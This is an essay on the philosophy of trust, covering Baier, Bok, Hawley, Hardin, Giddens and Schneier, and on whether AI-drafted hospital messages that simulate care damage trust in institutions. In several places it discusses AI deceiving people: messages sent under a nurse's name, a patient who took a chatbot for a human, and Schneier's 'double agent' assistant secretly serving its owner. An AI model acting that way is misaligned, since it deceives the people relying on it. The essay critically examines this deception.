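# Trust in institutions and AI that simulates sincerity and care

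## The argument that simulated care damages trust

Trust in a hospital, a court or a university depends partly on how the people who work there speak to those who rely on them. A nurse who sounds concerned gives a patient some reason to think the nurse means well. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that converse in ordinary language can now produce the same words of concern at almost no cost, and hospitals have begun sending patients messages that these systems wrote or helped write. Whether this damages trust in institutions is partly a philosophical question about what trust is and who deserves it, and partly an empirical question for surveys and experiments.

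### The hospital case

A patient opens her test results on a hospital's website one evening and finds a word that scares her. She writes to her care team in a message that shows her fear. The next morning she gets a reply that explains the result correctly, describes what will happen next, and ends with "I know how hard the waiting is. Please write again if you are worried." Suppose there are four versions of this story that differ only in where the reply's words came from.

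- Version A: a nurse wrote the reply.
- Version B: an AI drafted it, and the nurse read it, edited it and signed it.
- Version C: an AI sent it alone, in the nurse's name.
- Version D: an AI sent it, with a label that identifies it as AI.

Version B is already common. UC San Diego Health began using AI to draft replies to patients in the spring of 2023. According to *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025), hundreds of other institutions have since adopted the same tool, without clear guidelines on what to tell patients. UC San Diego Health decided to tell them, with a notice that, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, reads "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the clinician's name.

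If a hospital doesn't disclose that AI wrote a message, the patient may well assume a human did. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 people, who rated AI replies 0.30 points higher than human replies on a five-point satisfaction scale. Respondents were less satisfied, though, when told that AI wrote the reply than when told that a human did. Anand Chowdhury, one of the researchers, said in Healio's *Reassuring findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) that people who weren't told who wrote the message were about as satisfied as those told that a human did. He said patients might therefore assume a human author unless told otherwise, and that this assumption may change as they get used to AI.

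California law already treats the versions differently. Under AB 3030, a clinic or hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Neither is required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The law took effect on January 1, 2025 (BCLP, *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*). Version C violates the law, and version D complies if the reply also tells the patient how to contact a person. Version B can go out with no mention of AI, assuming the nurse is licensed.

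Something close to version C has also happened. *Generative AI as Third Agent* mentions a patient who was disappointed to discover that the human provider she thought she was corresponding with was a chatbot.

### The basic terms

To rely on a person or thing, such as an alarm clock, is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, whatever makes it do so. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier defined trust as a narrower kind of reliance, on another's goodwill, meaning concern for the person who trusts or for what that person has entrusted to the other. Someone who relies on goodwill can be betrayed as well as disappointed. Philosophers dispute whether goodwill is what separates trust from mere reliance, but most agree that something must, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. Pollsters and engineers often use the word "trust"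 more loosely, for any confidence that something will perform.

Trust is an attitude toward another party, while trustworthiness is a property of that party. Either can exist without the other, as when people trust a swindler or distrust an honest nurse.

An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules that people depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* lists hospitals, universities, governments and legal systems as typical examples, and describes them as structures of roles, each with its own tasks, that typically last for generations. The patient in the case writes to whoever fills the role of nurse, and may never have met that person.

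Signs of care are the words, tone and gestures that lead people to believe someone is sincere and concerned for them. A system simulates care when it produces these signs without the concern they normally indicate.

Chatbots get their kind manner from training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. If raters prefer gentle answers when a user sounds frightened, training makes such answers more likely, whether or not anything in the system amounts to concern.

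### Trust as a shared good

The idea that trust belongs to everyone comes largely from Sissela Bok, a philosopher who taught ethics at Harvard Medical School. According to Time, her book *Lying* (1978) called trust "a social good" that deserves the same protection as air and drinking water. Everyone benefits from such a good, and anyone can damage it a little for everyone else.

Robert Fullinwider reconstructs Bok's reasoning in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*. If people did not commonly tell the truth, nobody could believe anything they heard or read. They would have to check the simplest facts themselves, and would not know how, since education consists largely of trusting books. So everyone benefits when people generally tell the truth. A liar benefits twice, because a lie only works on people who expect honesty. She is a free rider, because she wants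 others to keep telling the truth while she lies. Unless she can explain why she should be an exception, fairness requires her to tell the truth like everyone else.

The argument so far shows why lying is unfair. The comparison with air adds that a lie also hurts people with no connection to it. Bok told the journalist Bill Moyers, in the television interview *Sissela Bok*, that when the news exposes one deceiver "it casts aspersion on all the others". She thought most public officials deserved trust but suffered from the suspicion anyway. In a March 1990 address (Shorenstein Center, 2012), she traced the process through Vietnam, Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair. Each deception added to the last, until voters suspected even the most honest politicians. Other people also began to copy the deceivers. Citizens who believed neither candidates nor newspapers could no longer interpret the only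 information they had to vote on.

In its June 1978 review of *Lying*, The New York Review of Books pointed out that if patients know doctors lie about bad results, they will not believe a doctor who truthfully says a tumor is benign. The honest doctor then can't comfort them, even though the comfort would be justified.

In a passage from *Common Values* (1995), quoted in The Dish's *Quote For The Day* (2010), Bok held that damage to trust builds up and is hard to reverse. She also held that people need some distrust, since pure trust would suit them no better than pure oxygen. Baier, who opened her paper with a line of Bok's about trust as an atmosphere, added that exploitation and conspiracy flourish in that atmosphere too. If patients stop trusting a hospital that deceives them, their distrust is a correct response. The damage lies in the deception and in any suspicion that spreads to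 hospitals that deceived no one.

### From lies to signs of care

Bok wrote about lies, which she defined as statements that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Version C of the hospital case plausibly contains a lie, since the hospital puts a nurse's name under a letter that no nurse has seen. Version D contains no false statement about its author. The signature in version B is accurate, at least if the nurse read the draft carefully and stands by it.

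A worry about all AI-written kindness therefore has to reach beyond lies, and Fullinwider supplies an example that shows how it might. A doctor enters a hospital room looking cheerful. The patient asks about her test results, and he answers, correctly, that they will be available tomorrow. He has already seen preliminary indications, and they are bad. Every word he spoke was true, and his manner deceived her. If a manner can mislead as a statement can, then misleading manners might pollute trust as lies do. The argument about AI takes that step:

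1. Institutions depend on trust, and trust is a good that everyone shares.
2. People judge trustworthiness partly by signs of care.
3. AI produces those signs without sincerity or care.
4. When AI does so widely, people either trust what does not deserve it or stop believing the signs.

Therefore, simulated care damages trust in institutions.

### What each premise needs

Bok gave a strong version of premise 1 in *Lying*, where she wrote that when trust in people's truthfulness "shatters or wears away, institutions collapse". The line is quoted in WWURA's short review of the book, also titled *Lying*. Someone who defends the premise has to show that institutions need trust, and that reliance would not serve them as well. Baier observed that people go on buying food from the local shop after a poisoning scare, because they have to eat and because they can count on the shopkeeper's interest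 in his profits. A hospital might likewise get by on licences, inspections and the fear of lawsuits. The defender would have to identify what the hospital loses when patients merely rely on it. Perhaps they hide symptoms, or never send the frightened message. The word "shares" needs separate support, from evidence that a loss of trust at one hospital reaches others.

Premise 2 is that trust rests partly on signs of care, and much of the argument depends on how large that part is. Patients also know, for example, that nurses hold licences, that the hospital treated a neighbor well, or that their last appointment ran two hours late. A researcher could measure how much signs of care matter by varying the tone of a message while keeping its content fixed. Asking people would not be enough, because cues such as body language can affect their trust without their noticing. It also matters whether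 the signs ever carried information. A nurse who adds two kind sentences at the end of a shift spends time on the patient that she could have used for something else, which is some evidence of concern. But much polite language carries no such information, like the "yours sincerely" at the foot of a letter, which the New York Review's critic mentions. It softens social life, though nobody takes it as a report of feeling. If patients read a hospital's warm phrases in the same way, they are not misled when an AI writes them.

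Half of premise 3 can be checked by observation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. Raters often judged the drafts as good as clinicians' own messages or better, and several studies singled out their empathy, although in live pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. The other half, the absence of sincerity and care, can't be established by reading messages alone, because it requires an account of what care is and reasons to think that the system lacks it. Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true, is one way to describe what might be missing. It is also necessary to decide whose care counts. The nurse in version B may feel exactly what the draft expresses. In version D the hospital's managers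 may have installed the system because patients were waiting days for an answer, in which case the letter reflects the managers' concern for patients, though the system that wrote it may have none.

Premise 4 predicts two possible outcomes, which need different evidence. In the first, the patient in version C believes the letter and feels looked after. To show that her trust is undeserved, one must show that the goodwill or competence she counted on is missing. A kind tone may hide a lack of either. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that AI drafts often missed the clinical context. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," said Sarah Preum, one of the researchers. In the second outcome, the patient later reads in a newspaper that hospitals send letters like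 hers without a nurse's involvement. The next time a nurse really does write to her, as in version A, she may discount every kind word. This repeats the benign tumor example, with tone in place of diagnosis. Evidence for this outcome would be a finding that people who learn of AI-written messages come to doubt human ones.

The premise also allows only two outcomes, so anyone defending it has to rule out a third. For example, reliable labels like the one in version D might let patients keep believing unlabeled messages. Or patients might learn to ignore tone and look at other things, such as whether the hospital calls back when it promised to.

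Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion needs some care, because the two outcomes in premise 4 change the amount of trust in opposite directions. People who trust what does not deserve it may trust more than before, and a poll would record an improvement. That counts as damage only if the term includes a worse fit between trust and trustworthiness, as well as a loss of trust. People who stop believing the signs do trust less, but the first thing they stop trusting is a way of writing. The patient may come to regard every sympathetic letter as machine output and still trust the hospital, because its surgeons once saved her mother. The argument applies to institutions only if doubt about the letters becomes doubt about the hospital that sends them.

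## Baier's account of trust

When Baier published "Trust and Antitrust", psychologists, sociologists and lawyers had written about trust, but moral philosophers had written little about it. She found passages on trust in God, some on trust in governments and a great many on contracts, but no general account of whom people should trust, in what way, and why. She started such an account by defining trust, and ended by proposing a way to tell a decent trust relationship from a corrupt one.

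### Accepted vulnerability

As a first approximation, Baier defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and she counted a lack of goodwill as well as ill will. A person who trusts is vulnerable because someone else could harm something she values. She accepts this vulnerability without expecting the harm, though Baier allowed that people can trust without noticing it. In a 1992 article quoted in ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, Baier inferred from this that only those with limited knowledge and control can trust, so an all-knowing and otherwise all-powerful God could not trust anyone.

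Trusting someone takes more than relying on them. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbors used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they relied on his habits and not on any concern he had for them. Relying on another person's mind isn't enough for trust either. A blackmailer depends on his victim's fear and a comedian on his audience's reactions, but neither trusts the people he depends on.

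Some cases do not fit the definition easily. Parents sometimes trust teenagers with the house or the car, half expecting them to abuse the privilege but hoping they will become trustworthy. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is arguably an exception to the rule that trust can be betrayed, since parents who expected trouble are more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed.

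Baier returned to the psychology of trust in her 1991 Tanner Lectures at Princeton, where she described trust as a belief, a feeling and an intention all at once. The belief is that the other person has goodwill and competence. The feeling is easiest to notice when it goes missing, as when someone moves from a friendly neighborhood to a tense one. The intention is a willingness to stay in the other person's power. She valued the friendly feeling for its own sake, as long as it was not "masking an evil".

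### What people hand over

Everyone needs other people's help to look after things they value, such as health, children and reputation, and a conversation can't exist without someone else. But anyone close enough to look after a thing can also damage it. Baier therefore modeled trust on entrusting, an idea she took from John Locke, in which A trusts B with a valued thing, C. The frightened patient in the hospital case trusts the nurse with her health and perhaps her peace of mind, but she may have no reason to trust the same nurse with her savings.

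B also gets discretion, some freedom to decide how to look after C. A reader for the journal objected that a child mailing a letter for a parent has no such freedom. Baier answered that the authorities in Washington had sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day. A child who finds the box sealed has to do something sensible, such as bringing the letter home, and the parent trusts him to do it.

People usually learn the limits of this freedom without instruction. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way, "however great his good will", because nobody put the walls in his care. Baier made a similar point about strangers in a library. She would be grateful to one who shoved her out of the way of falling books, but not to one who grabbed her from behind to teach her to be more careful in future, even if the motive was sincere.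 She had trusted the others with her safety at that moment, not with her education. So even for Baier, a trustworthy person needs competence and a sense of what others have entrusted to her, as well as goodwill.

Discretion also makes it easier to hide harm. A surgeon who botches an operation, or a plumber who does damage out of spite, can pass it off as an honest judgment that turned out badly, and so keep the trust that let him do it. Baier thought the special danger of trust was that it exposes people to "not yet noticed harm, or to disguised ill will". Removing the discretion would reduce this danger, but it would also make trust much less useful.

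In the Tanner Lectures, Baier used discretion to distinguish trustworthiness from dependability. Suppose a man's bank has a standing order to send a woman the same flowers every year on her birthday. She can count on the flowers, but if she said she trusted him to remember, she would be speaking ironically. Baier also discussed a John Updike story in which a father coaxes his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into a swimming pool, fails to catch him and has to pull him out. The mother slaps the father. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother, although she is the more predictable parent. Baier compared the mother to "a well-programmed robot" that can be relied on to attack anyone who endangers the child. She thought Harold's attitude made sense because his father had shown him affection and misjudged a catch, and incompetence is easier to cure than ill will.

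The philosopher Karen Jones pointed out that the formula "A trusts B with C" omits what she calls basal trust, a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*). Baier had partly conceded this when she wrote that there are people one would not trust with anything, and that one doesn't reach that view by going through one's possessions item by item.

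### Infants and contracts

Infants trust before they can choose anything. Baier reasoned that some trust must be inborn, since a newborn that treated all food as poison would not survive. She also thought trust was much easier to maintain than to start, so adult trust would seem miraculous if people began life with none. She first took accepting food as the sign of infant trust, but in a footnote to the lectures she instead followed psychologists and sociologists who look at whether a baby will let its parent out of sight.

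The parent has almost all the power, and the child can't bargain. Once the child is old enough to have reasons for confidence in her parents, the best one is that her good is also a good to them, which it is if they love her. Baier also accepted less noble grounds, since parents who mainly want to carry on the family name may still care a great deal about their child's health.

None of this looks like a contract, the kind of trust that modern moral philosophers had studied most. A contract suits adults of roughly equal power who have little reason to trust each other. It states what each must do and what happens if one of them doesn't. Infants can't make one, and for much of history wives and slaves had little they could promise. Baier suspected that philosophers overlooked other kinds of trust partly because nearly all the famous philosophers were men, and most had few dealings with women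 as adults.

Even between equals, contracts cover little of what people count on. When Baier lets a municipal plumber into her basement, she trusts him not to plant explosives there. No contract mentions explosives, and if he did plant them, she would not sue him for breach of contract. She also couldn't list the methods he may use on her drains unless she were a competent plumber herself. People can even show themselves untrustworthy by keeping an agreement, as Shylock, the moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, does when he insists on the letter of his bond. Baier would accept no more promises from a friend who arrived to help her move house and announced that he had left his suddenly ill mother to look after herself because he had promised to come.

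Promises are also unusual because someone can decide to accept one, whereas in general nobody can trust at will. An adult who hears "Trust me!" from a stranger reasonably asks why. Baier concluded that trust between parties to a contract is a limiting case, in which people take fewer risks for the sake of lesser goods.

### The climate of trust, and what thrives in it

People also trust strangers they have no contract with, because of what Baier called a climate of trust. A standard occupation, such as nursing, creates some trust in whoever holds the job. People tend to notice this climate only after something has damaged it.

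The Tanner Lectures add that trust "comes in webs, not in single strands". Baier imagined a mail carrier who always walks up a long shared drive to her door, until a neighbor's wolfhound bites him and he starts leaving her letters by the road. She forgives him. Because she never complains, everyone else who delivers to her starts stopping at the road too, even long after the dog has moved away. Soon the neighbors will probably get worse service as well. Forgiving too easily can damage a web of trust, and so can excessive suspicion.

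Baier gave examples of exploiters who relied on trust, including slaveowners who trusted their slaves to cook for them and men who trusted their wives to bring up sons who would dominate women in turn. In the lectures she added that members of a death squad may have every reason to trust one another, and that a firm can use a cozy family atmosphere to exploit its workers. Trust makes such arrangements work better, so destroying it can be right, and someone who betrays it may deserve praise. Baier wanted a way to recognize these cases.

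### The expressibility test

Baier's main example is an old-fashioned marriage in which the husband leaves the care of their young children to his wife. She decides from moment to moment what they need, and he may not understand or approve of every decision. His trust is sensible as long as he has no reason to think she has strong motives that conflict with what he is trusting her to do.

Suppose he begins to suspect that she is raising their daughters to overthrow men like him. He can still sensibly trust her if he is confident that her other motives will outweigh this one, perhaps because she would lose her children and her livelihood if he found her out. She can sensibly go on being dutiful for the same reason, or she can defy him in secret and rely on not getting caught. A marriage like this could last. Baier thought that if he decided only fear kept her in line, he would have stopped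 trusting her and would merely be relying on his threats. He would then be wise to leave her no discretion. Until that point he does trust her, and it is sensible to do so, but something in the relationship is "morally rotten".

Baier first proposed that a trust relationship is morally decent only if it can continue without the trusted person being successfully threatened or successfully covering up breaches of trust. She then generalized this to say that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that "would be weakened by the knowledge that the other relies on them". This is the expressibility test. It depends on what would happen if the two parties knew what the other relied on, so they need not actually tell each other.

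If the wife learns that her husband is counting on her fear, and she has normal pride, she will look for ways to make herself less vulnerable to him, and her discretion over the household gives her the means. Knowing that he relies on her fear starts to weaken it. The same happens if he relies on her servile devotion, or on her being too slow to see that he exploits her. In the last case, learning what he relies on means seeing the exploitation.

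The wife may also break her husband's trust and count on his gullibility, or on her ability to charm him into forgiving her. When he finds out what she is counting on, he becomes less gullible and harder to charm. Concealment fails most directly, because a cover-up ends once the other person knows about it.

Love passes Baier's test, because a wife who learns that her husband counts on her love for their children has no reason to love them less. Baier thought this knowledge would more likely strengthen her love, and she said the same of concern for a common good and professional pride. A nurse who hears that her patients depend on her to do her job well may take more care. Generosity and good nature are less predictable. People often don't mind others relying on these qualities when both sides show them, but someone whose generosity isn't returned may stop being generous once she sees that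 others have been counting on it.

The verdict also depends on what people have entrusted. Citizens trust the police partly because criminals fear them, and that trust would suffer if the fear disappeared. Citizens may also accept that intelligence officers keep secrets from them and still trust those officers.

One critic thought Baier had gone back to treating trust as a contract with explicit terms. Baier replied that contracts specify the services each side will provide, while her test leaves those services as vague as before and concerns the states of mind each side uses to get what it wants. She did grant that her test resembles contract law, since courts refuse to enforce contracts that involve fraud or duress, and her test extends the same idea to trust in general.

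### Limits and second thoughts

Baier admitted that the test applies to only two people at a time, while a person's trust in someone depends on whom else they trust or distrust. She called this an individualist defect, a fault she had also found in contract theories. The defect would matter for a patient who deals at once with a nurse, a hospital and the company that supplies its software. The test also barely fits brief encounters, such as those between strangers in a library, and is of little use for judging trust between generations that never meet.

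The test also assumes that people resent being used. Baier borrowed Plato's word *thumos* for the spirited part of the soul that takes offense, and conceded that without enough of it "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass". This seems to be the test's most serious limit, because oppression can wear down the resentment it relies on. A wife who grew up believing that women ought to fear their husbands may learn what her husband is counting on and still fear him.

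Testing trust can also destroy it. Baier compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive having its roots inspected, even if they were healthy. She suggested using the test only where some distrust already exists, and acknowledged that this is a risky bet that the existing arrangements are just.

Five years later she largely gave up the test. In a footnote to the Tanner Lectures she called it unusable and wrote that it had taken "self-understanding too much on trust". People often don't know why they or others behave well, but they manage anyway. They shake hands without asking about motives. They also trust uniforms, badges and framed certificates, although these are fairly easy to fake. Baier thought people would go mad if they couldn't trust such things.

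She turned instead to the conditions in which people tend to be trustworthy, especially how much power each side has. She recommended limits on power, more protection for the vulnerable and somewhere to take complaints. As a rough guide, she suggested trusting people who welcome a more equal relationship and who turn out to have had good reasons if they ask for time before explaining themselves. Her doubts about the test have less force in clear cases such as a cover-up, where we can see without a theory of motives that it depends on staying hidden. She still saw trust as a belief in other people's goodwill and competence.

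### Other accounts of what separates trust from reliance

Much of the later debate concerns that belief in goodwill. In 1994 Richard Holton objected that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Holton proposed that trusting someone means relying on her from what he called the participant stance, which involves treating her as responsible for her actions and being ready to feel betrayed if she fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critics reply that this doesn't explain when feeling betrayed is justified. Katherine Hawley added that people can take this stance without trusting. In her example, her partner relies on her to cook every night and treats her as a responsible person, but knows that she doesn't want dinner to become a matter of trust.

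Baier's entrusting model offers an answer to the trickster case. The trickster hopes to benefit from his victim's kindness, but he doesn't trust her, because he hasn't left anything of his own in her care. Both philosophers face another difficulty. People can decide to rely on someone for practical reasons, but trust doesn't respond to such reasons in the same way. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* therefore presents it as puzzling that trust could involve reliance at all. Baier's own remarks about "Trust me!" give this worry some support.

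Jones at first tried to repair the goodwill account. She noticed that people sometimes resent being trusted, though hardly anyone minds being thought kind. So in 1996 she argued that trusting someone also means expecting her to be moved by the thought that one is counting on her. By 2012 Jones had given up on goodwill. She argued that people often trust without it if it means friendly feeling, as when they trust strangers, and that stretching the word to cover conscientiousness and every other decent motive makes it "a meaningless catchall". She now holds that trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act, whatever their underlying motive, unless it is something like indifference or ill will. That requires them to know that someone is counting on them, whereas Baier thought people trust others all day long without the others noticing.

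Baier's concept of goodwill answers the dilemma because it is broad but still excludes some motives. She said goodwill could be minimal, and it can be concern for the thing entrusted as well as for the person. A nurse may dislike a patient and still care whether he recovers. Fear, mere habit and an interest in profit alone don't count. Professional pride is harder to classify because it passes the expressibility test, yet a nurse could be proud of her work and care little about anyone she treats. Baier never fully settled whether patients who count on such pride trust the nurse or only rely on her.

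Russell Hardin thought trust could rest on self-interest. In a passage from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, he says that I trust you because you value our relationship and therefore "encapsulate my interests in your own interests". This account suits dealings between people who know little about each other beyond their interests. Hardin did not count obedience at gunpoint as trust. According to Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, he held that the person with the gun is so certain of the other's interests that trust is irrelevant.

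The Stanford Encyclopedia objects to Hardin's account with the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He values the relationship and respects most of their interests, so he seems to count as trustworthy on Hardin's account. The women would disagree if they knew his motive. He also fails Baier's test, since he depends on their not knowing it. Baier's view is otherwise closer to Hardin's than it looks. She doubted that anyone could sort motives neatly into selfish and unselfish ones, and the loving parents she describes have their own stake in their child's happiness. But they value the child's good, whereas Hardin requires only that they value the relationship.

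Hawley dropped motives altogether. In her view, to trust someone is to believe that the person has a commitment to do something and will do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a person who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague who relies on the leftovers can't complain of betrayal when there are none, because nobody committed to feeding him. Hawley also argued that goodwill accounts get distrust wrong, since one can distrust a careless person without suspecting him of ill will. Baier's account partly avoids this objection, because her definition mentions a lack of goodwill as well as ill will, and she always required competence too.

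The commitment account also has counterexamples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes two of them. In Andrew Kirton's example, an enlisted sailor is struggling in the water after his ship has sunk. He trusts the navy rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, since the officers are fairly safe in lifeboats, and he feels betrayed when they keep it. In Jason D'Cruz's example, a financier bets that borrowers will default. He believes they are committed to repaying but doesn't rely on them to do so. On Hawley's account, this means he distrusts them, but D'Cruz thinks he need not distrust them.

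Hawley allows commitments to be implicit and to come with a role, so her account can cover much of what Baier had in mind, but it leaves discretion largely unaddressed. A nurse committed to answering every message within a day can keep that commitment with one correct sentence about a test result. Whether she cares about the patient determines whether she also notices that the patient is frightened and does something about it.

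## What it means to trust an institution

On Baier's account, a patient who trusts her nurse counts on the nurse's goodwill. It is less clear whose goodwill she counts on when she trusts the hospital. Only the people who work there can feel concern, and most of them have never heard of her. If a hospital can't have goodwill, then the first premise, that institutions depend on trust, may mean only that they depend on people's confidence in rules and incentives. According to Hawley's *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Baier wrote in 2013 that her account could not easily cover trust in organizations.

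### Whether reliability is enough

Hawley asked what people would lose if they stopped calling groups trustworthy and asked only whether they were reliable. The loss would be serious if we judged individuals this way, because nobody can require other people to be reliable in every way that would be convenient. We need the idea of trustworthiness to identify the ways in which they owe us reliability. Public institutions are different, in Hawley's view, because citizens can simply require them to be reliable in whatever respects matter.

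This seems to leave out resentment. A patient whose hospital misleads her may feel betrayed, but nobody should feel betrayed by something that was merely unreliable. Hawley replied that the patient can direct the feeling at the people responsible, even if she doesn't know who they are, just as a householder resents whoever wrote graffiti on her front door. The householder feels quite differently about the wind that blew litter into her garden. Hawley compared a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine, for which we can blame the designers, operators and maintainers. She tentatively concluded that "reliability is all that we need" from groups, but left open whether some groups might also be trustworthy.

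The comparison suits the first half of the reply in the hospital case, which explains a test result, better than the second half, which says "I know how hard the waiting is." A hospital can vouch for the explanation by running a good laboratory and checking the work, but it can't vouch for the second statement in the same way because it has no experience of waiting for a result.

Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepted much of what Hawley said about resentment but thought people could still trust groups, which takes more than relying on them. A corrupt politician may rely on weak courts to let him off, but it would be odd to say that he trusts them. Someone may likewise rely on the profit motive to make drug companies develop a Covid vaccine quickly without trusting the companies. Bennett argues that trusting a group means having confidence in its commitments and in its ability to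 act on them. The group must be able to take on commitments, carry them out and respond to reasons other people give it. For example, a company that runs a factory commits itself to following pollution rules, and a trade union can change its plans after its members argue with it.

Confidence in an institution isn't always just confidence in its staff. People can go on trusting an institution after everyone in it has changed. They can also think well of every employee and still expect the bureaucracy to fail them. In a thesis, Clark (2024) argues that organizations have the capacities trustworthiness requires.

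Bennett's account gives institutions more than reliability, but not quite trust in Baier's sense. He allowed that, where no duty is involved, someone who trusts in another's values can be let down without being betrayed. An institution probably comes nearest to goodwill when it keeps a commitment even though doing so is expensive. A hospital that staffs a night phone line at a loss, for example, shows concern for its patients' health in its budget, whatever its managers feel.

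### Hardin's doubts about government

Hardin's view that trust rests on a valued relationship makes trust in government hard to establish, because most officials have never met the citizens they serve and have no relationship with them to value. The political theorist Mark Warren similarly wrote that in politics the convergence of interests "cannot be taken for granted". *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) quotes and disputes this passage, objecting that matching interests are not what people care about when they want to trust a politician.

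Hardin did not think the lack of trust was necessarily a problem. Distrust of government is an old theme in liberal thought, found in David Hume and James Madison, according to the publisher's summary of Hardin's *Trust*. In *Government without trust*, Hardin (2013) added that public trust may be falling because economies now depend less on state control, so people will need to trust governments less than they used to. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, replied that trust in government may be overrated, but that calling it impossible or unnecessary goes too far. The economic argument also applies less well to other institutions, such as hospitals, which sick people need just as much in a globalized economy.

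Polls are a poor way to determine what it means to trust an institution. Levi (2022) warned in *The Obligations of Government & the Responsibilities of the Governed* that people asked a general question about trust in government may be thinking of the politicians in office at the time.

### Access points

In *Trust and Power* (1979), the sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished personal trust, which grows out of familiarity and past dealings, from system trust, which is confidence in institutions and other impersonal systems. In a later essay, *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), he called system trust "confidence". People have confidence when they don't consider alternatives, as when they leave the house each morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose to take a risk, such as leaving a child with a new babysitter, and would regret the choice if it went wrong. This sense of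 trust is looser than Baier's because it requires a decision but no belief in anyone's goodwill.

Luhmann thought that large systems need both confidence and trust, which fits the first premise, even though he wrote that taking part in the economy or in politics "requires confidence, but not trust". People who lack confidence feel alienated but may carry on much as before, while people who lack trust stop doing things that involve risk, such as investing or getting medical treatment early. This suggests that patients who merely put up with a hospital would still arrive by ambulance, but might not write in about a frightening word on a screen.

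Luhmann also noticed that people who think badly of a system often speak well of the part they know, such as their own bank or a considerate doctor in a state health service. He suggested that these good dealings might protect confidence in the system. But if patients can like their doctor while despising the health service, their dealings with the doctor may have no effect on their confidence in the service.

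Anthony Giddens gave a fuller account of the connection in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990). Most people can't judge medicine or aviation for themselves, so they trust bodies of knowledge they don't understand. He called this kind of trust a faceless commitment. People meet representatives of these systems at what he called access points, where the judge is grave, the doctor solemn and the cabin crew cheerful. Giddens thought the crew's calm probably reassures passengers as much as any number of safety statistics. It reassures them about both the crew and the engineering, which they can't inspect. Everyone knows that they are really trusting the system, but access points remind them that "flesh-and-blood people" operate it.

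Access points are also where a system is most vulnerable. A woman whose heating engineers keep failing may learn to fix the boiler herself. An investor who loses money on a broker's advice may move his savings to a bank account or into gold, but he can hardly stop using money. Giddens expected people who can't leave a system to develop a resigned cynicism. A seriously ill patient usually can't leave, so a hospital that counted only the patients who went elsewhere would miss most of the lost trust.

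On this account, the reassuring manner doesn't have to be sincere. Giddens described it as a performance, and said that professionals keep part of their work out of sight because patients who knew about every mistake on the ward would trust the staff less. But a machine might not give the performance as well as a person who shares the risk. A flight attendant may smile because it is her job, but if she looks calm in turbulence, passengers still learn something, because she has flown through a lot of it and has as much to lose as they do.

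Giddens supported his claims with everyday examples and did not measure how much trust an institution loses after a bad encounter. Kroeger (2017) wrote in *Facework* that few concepts yet explain how trust in a person becomes trust in an organization. Morgner (2013) noted in *Trust and Confidence* that writers usually see system trust as less intense than personal trust but more stable. If they are right, a single bad letter might end a patient's trust in a nurse but hardly affect the patient's view of the hospital.

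### Schneier on friends and services

In December 2023 the security expert Bruce Schneier applied a similar distinction to AI in *AI and Trust*. He described a morning when he trusted his phone to wake him, a driver to take him to the airport, and thousands of strangers not to attack him or poison his breakfast. He divided such cases into interpersonal trust, which concerns a person's intentions, and social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organizations will behave predictably. His social trust is what Baier calls reliance.

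Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technology support social trust. Someone who wants a package taken across town can ask a friend or pay the post office. Either may deliver it, but only the second arrangement can grow into a worldwide delivery company. To work on a large scale, however, social trust has to rely on rules that ignore most of the context and can contain prejudice.

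English uses the word "trust" for both friends and services, so people confuse the two kinds of trust and treat a service as if it were a friend. Companies encourage the mistake with mascots and chatty social media accounts. Schneier thought companies did not deserve this friendship, because only the law and the risk to their reputations limit how badly they behave.

Schneier expected AI to make the confusion much worse. People readily assume that things are what they appear to be, and with other people this usually works. An AI assistant talks like a person, but it is a system that a company built and controls. It will also know a great deal about its user, because it needs that knowledge to be useful. Schneier called such a system a double agent, one that appears to work for the user while secretly working for its owner. When a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether it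 is the best deal or whether the hotel paid for the recommendation. He insisted that companies choose to give these systems a human manner, and could make them look as impersonal as a search engine.

The mistake also hides the power institutions have over people. People sometimes have to rely on the local police or a dominant company because they have no alternative. Schneier thought they would soon have to rely on AI in the same way, and that someone absorbed in a friendly character would forget the company behind it.

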